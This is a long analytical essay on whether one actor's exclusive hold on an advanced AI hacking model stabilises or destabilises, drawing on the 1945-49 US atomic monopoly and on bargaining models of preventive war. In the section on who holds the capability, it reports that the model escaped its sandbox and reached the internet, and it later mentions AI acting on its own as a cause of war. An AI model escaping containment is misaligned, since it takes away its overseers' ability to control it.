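# Does Sole Possession of Dangerous AI Hacking Capability Stabilise or Destabilise?

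## What sole possession means and what would make it stable

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws better than any other known system, but kept it from general release. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast conversation with two former US officials, the host Jordan Schneider compared the situation to the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The comparison raises an old dispute in nuclear strategy over whether conflict and arms racing become more or less likely when only one actor has a dangerous capability.

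Nearly all software contains mistakes. Some of them, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, as in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the model. RAND, a research institute, also counts flaws that the maker knows about but that have no public fix. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into or take over a system. A patch is corrected code from the software's maker, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

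An AI model is, physically, a large file of numbers, its parameters or weights. The maker of a closed model keeps the file and lets others use it through an interface the maker controls. With an open-weight model anyone can download the file. The maker can then neither monitor its use nor take it back, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.)

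### Sole at what, and held by whom

A sole holder is the only actor able to use a capability at a stated level, so whether an actor counts as one depends on the level chosen. This level, the capability threshold, is the performance on a test or task at which a model counts as having the capability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from building exploits. Mythos Preview looks much less alone in finding flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes a test by the security firm AISLE, which sells its own flaw-finding system. AISLE isolated the code behind one of Anthropic's showcase flaws and gave it to eight small or cheap models, all of which spotted the problem. This was easier than the real task because someone had already picked out the right function. In a follow-up, five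 of six models at least sometimes reported a flaw in the corrected code too.

Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model. In an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was rerun. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to develop exploits than its ability to find flaws, so exploit development was in effect the threshold for restricting the model.

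A stricter threshold is completing a whole attack. Testers measure this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out an intrusion from beginning to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Nobody defends that network, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded ones. In the spring of 2026, then, many models could spot a flaw in a page of code, but only Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones, and in AISI's first round no model could finish Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems. Epoch AI later cited three successes in ten on Cooling Tower for the stronger version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given its partners.

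"Holder" is ambiguous as well, because at least four candidates were in play.

An AI model does the hacking itself, so if it can act against its makers' wishes, it too holds the capability. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that Anthropic disclosed the model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and connected to the internet.

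The company has the weights and decides who may use them. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, points out that it is unusual for a hacking tool this strong to come from a commercial product plan, since earlier ones came from state intelligence agencies.

The government with legal power over the company may also count as a possessor. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give three reasons to treat an American firm's capability as the US government's: the government may buy it, the firm and the government may grow closer, and foreign governments may believe they are close already. Their example of the last is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which Chinese military researchers connected with American state power. Goldstein instead stresses the distance between the two, pointing out that the leading AI firms generally work without the government as a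 partner and that Anthropic was at the time in a legal battle with the Pentagon.

Anthropic also gave access to eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AISI, part of a foreign government, had the model for testing. A rival planning its response has to guess which of these it is facing.

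### Three tests of stability

The vocabulary of stability comes from nuclear strategy. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces it to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which showed how the mere fear of a surprise attack can push a state in a crisis to attack first. A situation has crisis stability when no side gains by attacking first, and arms-race stability when no side feels pressed to build more or faster.

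Acton regards the two as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears losing its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike, and this was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Schelling and Acton were both describing how weapons affect an existing quarrel, and neither thought that weapons alone cause wars.

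These ideas don't fit a monopoly well. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes Schelling's concept as based on mutual vulnerability, in which two superpowers can each destroy the other. Under a monopoly, the side without the capability can still strike first with whatever else it has, including missiles, saboteurs and ordinary hackers. If it does so because it expects the balance to worsen, that is a preventive attack, and a test of crisis stability under a monopoly has to include such attacks.

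A monopoly should also be judged on its durability, meaning how long only one holder has the capability. Opinions differ sharply on how durable an AI monopoly would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of feedback loops in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI until others cannot catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) doubts that a huge lead is likely, because current security cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model's weights. Whether durability is good or bad depends on other factors, since a long monopoly gives defenders more time but may also give rivals more to fear.

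An invented case shows how a monopoly can pass one test of stability and fail another. Country A has the only model that can switch off the power grid of its neighbour, B, and B knows it. B can cut its grid off from outside networks within an hour, so its generals gain nothing by shooting first in a border dispute. B's government still invests heavily in a model of its own and has one in eight months. A's monopoly was stable in a crisis but unstable as an arms race, and it was brief. The result changes if B lacks the chips and engineers to compete and does not try, and if A's model can blind B's missile-warning radars overnight. There is then no race and the monopoly lasts for decades, but in the next border dispute B's generals have a strong reason to fire before A blinds the radars.

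### How a hacking capability differs from a bomb

The first difference is that copying a model takes only storage space, whereas each atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. AISI notes that once an open-weight model is released, people can permanently strip its safeguards and pass on copies. Building an equivalent from scratch is harder. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Mythos appeared to have needed enormous computing power, which limits who can train such a model for a while. A monopoly of this kind can therefore be secure against competitors who train their own models but vulnerable to theft.

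A cyberweapon also works only while the flaw it exploits exists. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, list what a victim must do to end its usefulness: detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn its signatures, then write and install a patch. *A Matter of Time*, a journal article, argues that this short life makes cyberweapons different from other weapons in kind as well as degree. The short life also gives states a reason to keep cyberweapons secret. A state can display a missile without weakening it, but Buchanan expects that a government bent on offence would want a capability like Mythos "kept quiet so that people don't go looking". Such secrecy makes deterrence harder, because deterrence depends on the other side knowing what you have. An AI model, however, stays useful after an exploit is patched, because it can look for another flaw as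 long as undiscovered ones remain. The oldest flaw Anthropic reported had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

Finally, the same tool can be used for defence. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. An atomic bomb cannot make a city bomb-proof, but the holder of a hacking model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software. Since rival countries run many of the same operating systems, a published patch protects them too, if they install it. Krishnan is less reassured, because an attacker needs only one open flaw while a defender has to close them all. He adds that because both skills are in the "same model", the holder cannot share the defensive skill without the offensive one. When Anthropic made its announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than one per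 cent of the flaws it had found.

### The two positions

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly "destabilizing" and says the later balance of terror brought stability. Applied to AI hacking, the argument depends on a series of steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

1. Rivals notice the lead in time to respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), expects that China would see an American breakaway coming if it took months or years. A sudden jump might catch Beijing unawares. A public announcement removes the doubt.

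2. They fear that the holder will use the capability against them. In the extreme version they fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its owner to impose its will on all rivals lastingly. Patell and Guest think such a lead may be impossible, but a rival's belief in it would be enough to create the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may instead dismiss the whole idea as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war.

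3. They cannot trust promises. This is the commitment problem, the inability of a state to promise believably that it will not use power it is about to gain. Patell and Guest split it in two. Penalties that would restrain a government today may look trivial once it has overwhelming power, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change. The problem eases if rivals are unsure that the advantage is real or expect it to be temporary, because then a little reassurance may go a long way.

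4. So they build, steal or strike. Building an equivalent because someone else has one is counter-development. It damages arms-race stability, while theft mainly shortens the monopoly, and only a strike starts a war. *Against racing to AGI* expects both sabotage and physical attacks from states that fear subjugation. Patell and Guest report that scholars disagree enormously about how likely preventive conflict is.

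The stabilising case has a different build. It consists of four separate reasons, and some can survive the failure of others.

1. Rivals cannot win, so they do not fight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this view, grants its "intuitive appeal": the best-armed nation has been able to deter aggression and protect its interests. The premise compares fighting with peace today. A preventive attacker makes another comparison, between fighting today and fighting later from a worse position, and may accept poor odds for that reason. Nor does a monopoly on hacking disarm anybody. IAPS doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival might lose badly in cyberspace and still be able to inflict terrible harm.

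2. The leader need not hurry. With no competitor close behind, the holder can test its model, restrict access and put off release. China Books Review's *Before parity* would turn such a pause into a principle between Washington and Beijing, a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model crosses a set threshold. The same article doubts that serious talks on control can begin before China has comparable capabilities, which is an argument against relying on the monopoly for long.

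3. An attack has only one plausible author. If a single actor can carry out a certain kind of intrusion, the victim knows whom to blame. The holder cannot hide, and an outsider cannot easily frame it. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes the danger on the other side of this premise, the catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear powers against each other. Panda's title names AI acting on its own as a possible source. For the premise to hold, victims must be able to rule out a partner with access, a thief with a copy and the model itself.

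4. Defenders repair the flaws before others catch up. The lag is the time between one model reaching a capability threshold and another reaching it, and it gives defenders their head start. Finding a flaw, writing the patch and installing it everywhere that matters must together take less time than the lag. In mid-2026 AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed models they matched, with the smaller gap on short, isolated tasks and the larger on cyber ranges. Those matches were with models older than Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that they do not predict how soon open-weight models will equal its jump. On the repair side, ChinaTalk's guests pointed to software whose makers no longer exist and to power and water systems whose operators can rarely shut them down for an update. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, but allow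 that attackers could gain first.

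## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. In those four years the Soviet Union built its bomb with the help of stolen American secrets, and some Americans argued for attacking before it could finish. The Soviet Union also started a crisis with the United States over Berlin before it had a bomb. The two countries never went to war. How much the monopoly contributed to that depends first on how strong it was.

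### A small and clumsy arsenal

For the first two years the monopoly was mainly one of factories and knowledge, because the United States had hardly any bombs. In the spring of 1947 it had parts for perhaps seven, none fully assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that military planners thought they needed about four hundred to defeat the Soviet Union, and that the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few they had. A witness recalled that President Harry Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile that year.

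The official stockpile figures, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, are lower than those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Part of the gap may come from counting at different times of year, since *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, gives the official figure of 13 as the number at the end of June 1947.

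| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The standard bomb of 1947 and 1948, the Mark III, was hard to use. Norris and colleagues describe it as too large and heavy, with a weak tail, overcomplicated fuses and a long assembly procedure. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry it, and Strategic Air Command, the long-range bombing force, had 23 of these at the end of 1946 and 35 in the spring of 1948. By January 1949 the force had grown to more than 120 atomic-capable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare. Montgomery (1950), in a briefing for the command, counted half of 512 aircraft as equipped for atomic bombs. The Mark IV, the first bomb the United States mass-produced, went into production in March 1949, five months before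 the monopoly ended.

The secrecy that protected the monopoly also kept it weak. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the bombs, had to clear every mechanic who worked on the modified planes. By March 1947 it had approved 124 people and had a backlog of more than 3,200. When the new B-45 bomber arrived that year, the air force discovered that the atomic bomb did not fit inside, because nobody had told the manufacturer the bomb's size.

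Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, argues that Truman bombed Japan mainly to make it surrender but also expected the bomb to help him deal with the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin. The Americans hoped the Soviets would be more pliable when foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, weeks after the bombing, but they were more stubborn. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, and he called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, but the bomb gave Americans the confidence to take on commitments abroad. Holloway considers the most important of these to be the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which bound the United States to defend Western Europe.

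### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet scientists had worked on a bomb during the war, but only on a small scale. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Holloway attributes the urgency to Stalin's belief that the bombing of Japan was a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the peace settlement. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date for the first test. The scientists missed it by twenty months, which puts the target around the beginning of 1948.

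The Soviet atomic project's supply of materials gives some idea of its priority in a country devastated by war. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, that by January 1947 was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Soviet officials also brought in German specialists, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and the uranium chemist Nikolaus Riehl, whose team was soon producing uranium at a new complex outside Moscow.

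This is a clear case of counter-development, but the monopoly was only one possible cause. Britain had joined the American project as a junior partner in 1943. After Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946, Britain resumed its own work and tested a bomb in October 1952. The British had no reason to expect an American attack. Fear of the sole holder can make a rival hurry, but a friendly state may also want its own capability, for status or to avoid depending on someone else's decisions.

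Espionage helped the Soviet bomb project a good deal. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet officer who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the safes of the department for atomic espionage. They covered reactors, uranium enrichment and bomb testing. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, used the stolen material to check his own team's results. He also had to work out whether the Americans had planted false data in it, so his scientists could not skip the experiments.

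Burr (2009), drawing on Holloway's research, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union "a year or two", so without spies the monopoly would probably have ended in 1950 or 1951. The saving was not larger because stolen documents could not supply uranium or plutonium. The United States had secured most of the world's rich ore through mining and purchases. Some of that ore was more than 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained one or two per cent. Even after its first test, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949 or for a third until 28 December. Some of what Soviet scientists learned was also public. Steury points to information that the United States published after the war, and to the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work, which no secrecy could have hidden after Hiroshima.

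### The attempt to put the bomb under international control

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants to help prepare the American position. The panel was led by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and its report appeared in March.

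The consultants considered inspection weak because the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can serve power stations or bombs. Inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, instead of governments, control the world's uranium and run the plants that could produce bomb material. Countries would keep the harmless uses for themselves. Opening a mine outside the Authority would be a violation whatever the mine's purpose, and other countries could see it long before it led to a bomb. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would start far ahead of the others if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages.

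Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. In a speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch added punishments for violators and demanded that no great power be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, controls would follow, and the veto would stay. On 1 July, while the commission was considering both proposals, the United States exploded one of its few bombs in a test at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved a version of the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not control Soviet mines without Soviet consent, and the talks petered out over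 the next two years.

The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have had to open its territory to foreigners and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Surveys of Soviet mines and factories would also have given American bombers a target list. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington, so a Soviet government without a veto could expect to lose important votes. And if the system broke down halfway, the Soviet Union would have stopped learning how to build a bomb while the Americans still knew how.

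Gromyko's proposed sequence had the same defect in reverse, because it asked the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what Beria was doing. Each government wanted the other to take the first irrevocable step, and neither could credibly promise to follow. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that half-measures were useless against a weapon this destructive, so only total cooperation would have made either side safe, and that these two governments were about the least likely in history to attempt it. They add that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but news of Soviet atomic spies made it politically suicidal. By the time Baruch spoke, the Soviet crash programme was ten months old, and it is hard to think of an offer that would have persuaded Stalin to stop it.

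### Why the United States did not attack first

A sole holder that expects to lose its monopoly has an obvious motive for preventive attack, and a number of Americans argued for striking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that the United States should destroy the atomic plants of any country outside its alliances before that country could become a threat. According to Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy who seemed to be preparing an air attack became widespread among military planners. They were often cryptic about it because shooting first offended a strong American belief about how the country should fight. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, but the government disowned his speech.

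By then the monopoly had been over for a year. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the best-known study of such thinking, begins in 1949. American officials took preventive war more seriously once the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal than they had when it had no bombs. The mistaken intelligence estimates may have helped keep the peace, because an official who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 had little reason to press for war in 1947.

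The Truman administration never adopted the idea. NSC 30, its first formal policy on atomic war, issued in September 1948, required the military to plan for using the bomb but left the decision to the president alone. NSC 68, a review of national strategy in April 1950, considered a preventive attack and rejected it.

A preventive war would also have been very difficult to win. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The next war plan, Offtackle, assumed that the Red Army would take most of Western Europe despite the bombing. Holloway summarises the rest of the plan as a repeat of the Second World War, with the Western allies holding Britain and North Africa, bombing the enemy and eventually fighting their way back onto the continent. To attack only the Soviet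 bomb project, the United States would have needed to know where its plants were and what they depended on. The project was deep inside the country under tight police control, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence even of the uranium deposits in the Urals that supplied it.

Truman's feelings about the bomb are another possible explanation. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, by Wellerstein, portrays him as deeply hostile to nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2025) describes a White House meeting on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin crisis, at which the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to hand the atomic bombs over to the armed forces. Truman replied: "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said that it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that he would not treat it like rifles and cannon. Two days later he told his cabinet that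 the bombs would stay with the civilian commission.

In September 1948 Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but that nobody should doubt he would do it if necessary. We cannot tell from this record whether a president with four hundred bombs and fewer scruples would have struck, because Truman had strong scruples and, until near the end of the monopoly, very few bombs.

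### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state or, failing that, to push them out of the city. About two million people depended on the supplies he had cut off. The blockade suggests that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world does not reliably prevent challenges.

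The United States and Britain answered with an airlift. In July Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Europe, which Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy during these years. The planes were the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* also describes them as non-nuclear. The atomic bombs stayed in the United States with Lilienthal's commission. In September, American officials were still discussing storage sites in Britain that would have cut ten days from the time needed to use them.

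Soviet forces flew their own aircraft in the air corridors to Berlin but did not shoot down the transports, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The bomb may have held him back, since he had to reckon with American escalation. But he also had a country to rebuild, and the airlift made shooting unnecessary for the West and risky for him. The Americans were careful too. Truman did not accept proposals to force an armed convoy through to the city, though a president confident in his monopoly might have. The bomb did not prevent the crisis, and it was at most one of several reasons why nobody fired.

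### The bomb that was not due until 1953

American intelligence badly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In October 1946 analysts at the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury shows that further work made their forecasts more precise but less accurate. In December 1947 they doubted that the bomb could come before 1953. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director sent to Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable.

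Steury dates the last appearance of that forecast to 24 August 1949, five days before the test. But Burr found that on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, the analysts again named mid-1953 as the most probable date. The director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". The forecast's earliest date was wrong by about ten months and its most probable date by nearly four years. Even if spies saved the Soviet Union two years, the most probable date would still have been wrong by nearly two.

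Most of the error came from the assumption that the Soviet Union lacked uranium. The analysts based this on prewar geological surveys and on British and American efforts to buy up ore elsewhere, despite good evidence to the contrary. Their source at Bitterfeld had reported the calcium shipments, wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported his account, and their own calculation suggested that the Soviet Union could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. A June 1947 summary noted that so much calcium pointed to two large reactors, but dismissed the idea because the known uranium reserves could not feed them. The analysts also judged Soviet progress by the pace of the American project, although Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The matter also received surprisingly little attention, as none of the roughly eighty estimates that the office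 produced between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

The United States might easily have gone on believing it had a monopoly after the first Soviet test. The air force did not have routine flights looking for radioactive dust until the spring of 1949. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up dust from the test. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Stalin had kept the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. Truman's announcement of the test on 23 September probably stunned him, according to Burr.

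Stalin was right to worry, because the Soviet test gave new force to work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. American scientists had studied the weapon since the war but had no workable design. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* records both sides of the secret argument that followed the test. Opponents argued that the United States could not persuade other countries to forgo the weapon unless it did so itself. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that holding back would mean choosing to become a second-class power or, worse, surrendering. Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950.

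Truman also ordered a study of what the Soviet test meant, which produced NSC 68. NSC 68 predicted that Soviet forces would be capable of a nuclear surprise attack by 1954 or 1955, and called for a rapid expansion of every kind of American force. Holloway notes that such an expansion seemed unrealistic in April 1950. Two months later North Korea invaded the South, and by 1953 the American defence budget had tripled.

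### The peace and the race

The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war between 1945 and 1949, but this is weak evidence that a monopoly keeps the peace by leaving rivals helpless, because the Soviet Union was not helpless. It could not attack American cities on a large scale, but it could overrun Western Europe, and American planners expected it to succeed if it tried. Each side could therefore badly damage something the other valued. Holloway finds that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking easy to intimidate. He argues that it made relations more tense than they would otherwise have been, although few people on either side expected a war soon.

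Historians disagree about how much the end of the American monopoly contributed to the Korean War. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean plan. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, and the dates favour his view. Almost four weeks after the Soviet test, Stalin's government told the North Koreans not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, when his scientists had barely enough plutonium for three bombs. The Soviet bomb probably mattered more later in 1950, when China was deciding whether to enter the war, because those in favour argued that an alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the United States from using its own bombs.

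The evidence on arms racing is much stronger, and it suggests that the monopoly was destabilising. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States did not use its lead to slow down either. Its stockpile nearly quadrupled between 1947 and 1948 on the official count, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, as relations with Moscow worsened and better designs became available. Losing the monopoly then accelerated the build-up, and the stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) finds that in later decades, too, the United States kept looking for safety in a technical lead, and the Soviet Union eventually matched each one.

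## Later nuclear monopolies and the theory of preventive war

The United States let the Soviet Union build a nuclear bomb rather than attack to prevent it. Other governments that stood to lose a nuclear monopoly have since faced the same choice, and a few attacked. Political scientists often explain preventive attacks with a bargaining theory, in which unequal power between states is fairly safe and the danger comes from an expected shift in power.

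### Why a leader may attack before a rival catches up

War destroys wealth that two governments could have shared, so some deal would always leave both better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fail to reach it even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. The leading state cannot trust a weak rival's promise to be generous once it is strong, which is the commitment problem of the title.

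In an invented example, a leader and a rival have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. Each year the rival makes an offer, and the leader either accepts it or goes to war. A war this year decides who gets both prizes, and the leader would have a 0.9 chance of winning it. By next year the rival will be stronger, and the leader's chance will be only 0.4. Each side loses 0.3 in a war, whoever wins.

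If the leader attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5. If it waits, the rival can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rival needs to offer only what the leader could get by fighting for the remaining prize, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to the leader, so it attacks. The war leaves the rival with 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 1.6 and the rival 0.4. But the rival would then have to hand over at least 0.6 next year, when it would need to offer only 0.1 to avoid a war.

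If the cost of war rises to 1.0, the leader accepts peace. Attacking now is worth 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Peace is worth up to 1, because the rival can offer the whole of this year's prize, although the leader would get nothing next year, when fighting would no longer be worth its cost. With these odds, the leader attacks whenever a war costs less than 0.8.

If the leader's chance stayed at 0.9 in both years, war would not occur at either cost. With a war cost of 0.3, for example, the rival could avoid war by giving up 0.9 this year and 0.6 next year. A lasting monopoly may humiliate the side without the weapon, but in this theory the leader has a reason to start a war only if it expects the monopoly to end.

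Powell's condition for war is stricter than the one in the example because it does not depend on who makes the offers. It requires that even the most generous promise the rising side could be trusted to keep would be too little to prevent war. In the example, the rival could secure 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 next year by fighting. If it gave up everything above that, the leader would get 0.7 next year, and peace would be worth up to 1.7, more than war. The leader attacks only because it expects the rival to offer too little. But if the leader's chance next year fell to 0.1, the rival could secure 0.6 by fighting. Peace would then be worth at most 1.4 to the leader, and no bargaining arrangement could prevent the war.

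Whether war occurs therefore depends on the size and speed of the shift. Powell also analyses a version in which patient governments bargain indefinitely and the declining side makes the offers. War follows if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The same total shift spread over many years may pass peacefully, because each year's loss is too small to be worth a war.

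The mechanism also applies to crisis stability. When attacking first improves the odds of winning, a government that keeps negotiating shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. Powell adds that a state can have a reason to fight even if its power is not declining, because maintaining forces to deter a rival indefinitely may cost more than a single attempt to eliminate the threat.

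All this assumes that a war settles the matter, but an attack on a weapons programme often only delays the programme. Suppose that peace gives the leader a total of 1.1 over two years, while an attack costing 0.3 wins this year's prize with a probability of 0.9 but leaves next year's prize open. If the rival recovers in time, the leader gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 this year and 0.1 next year, a total of only 0.7. If the delay lasts through next year, the leader still has its 0.9 chance of winning and can demand another 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The attack therefore makes sense only if the delay is more than 80 per cent likely to last. For a raid costing only 0.1, that threshold falls to 40 per cent.

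Real governments don't know these numbers. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a formal study, assumes that states estimate shifts in power from past and present strength, whereas earlier models usually assume that states foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the earlier models predict. The mistaken American forecasts of the Soviet bomb may have reduced the risk of war in the same way.

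### Programmes that nobody can see

Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that governments cause most large, rapid shifts in power by choosing to invest in weapons, whereas economic growth simply happens to states. If the leading state can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails because its threat to attack anyone who starts building deters its rival.

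The threat fails when the rival can hide its work, because the rival may then hope to finish a weapon before the leader finds out. The leader knows this too, so it may attack on suspicion. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern. The United States went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned, and Saddam Hussein could not prove that they were gone.

For Debs and Monteiro, inspection keeps the peace by making the leader's threat effective and protecting states that are not building weapons. AI is hard to inspect because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a hacking model or a translation service.

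### Is one dominant power safer than several?

Powell, Debs and Monteiro study what happens while power is shifting. A separate, long-running debate is about which distribution of power is safer once it has settled.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued from 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. Wars often start because leaders misjudge their chances, but they can easily foresee the damage that even a few nuclear weapons could do. A weak state with a small arsenal can therefore deter a strong one, since the attacker has to be almost certain of destroying every bomb. On this view, a monopoly is a poor arrangement because only one side has a reason to be careful.

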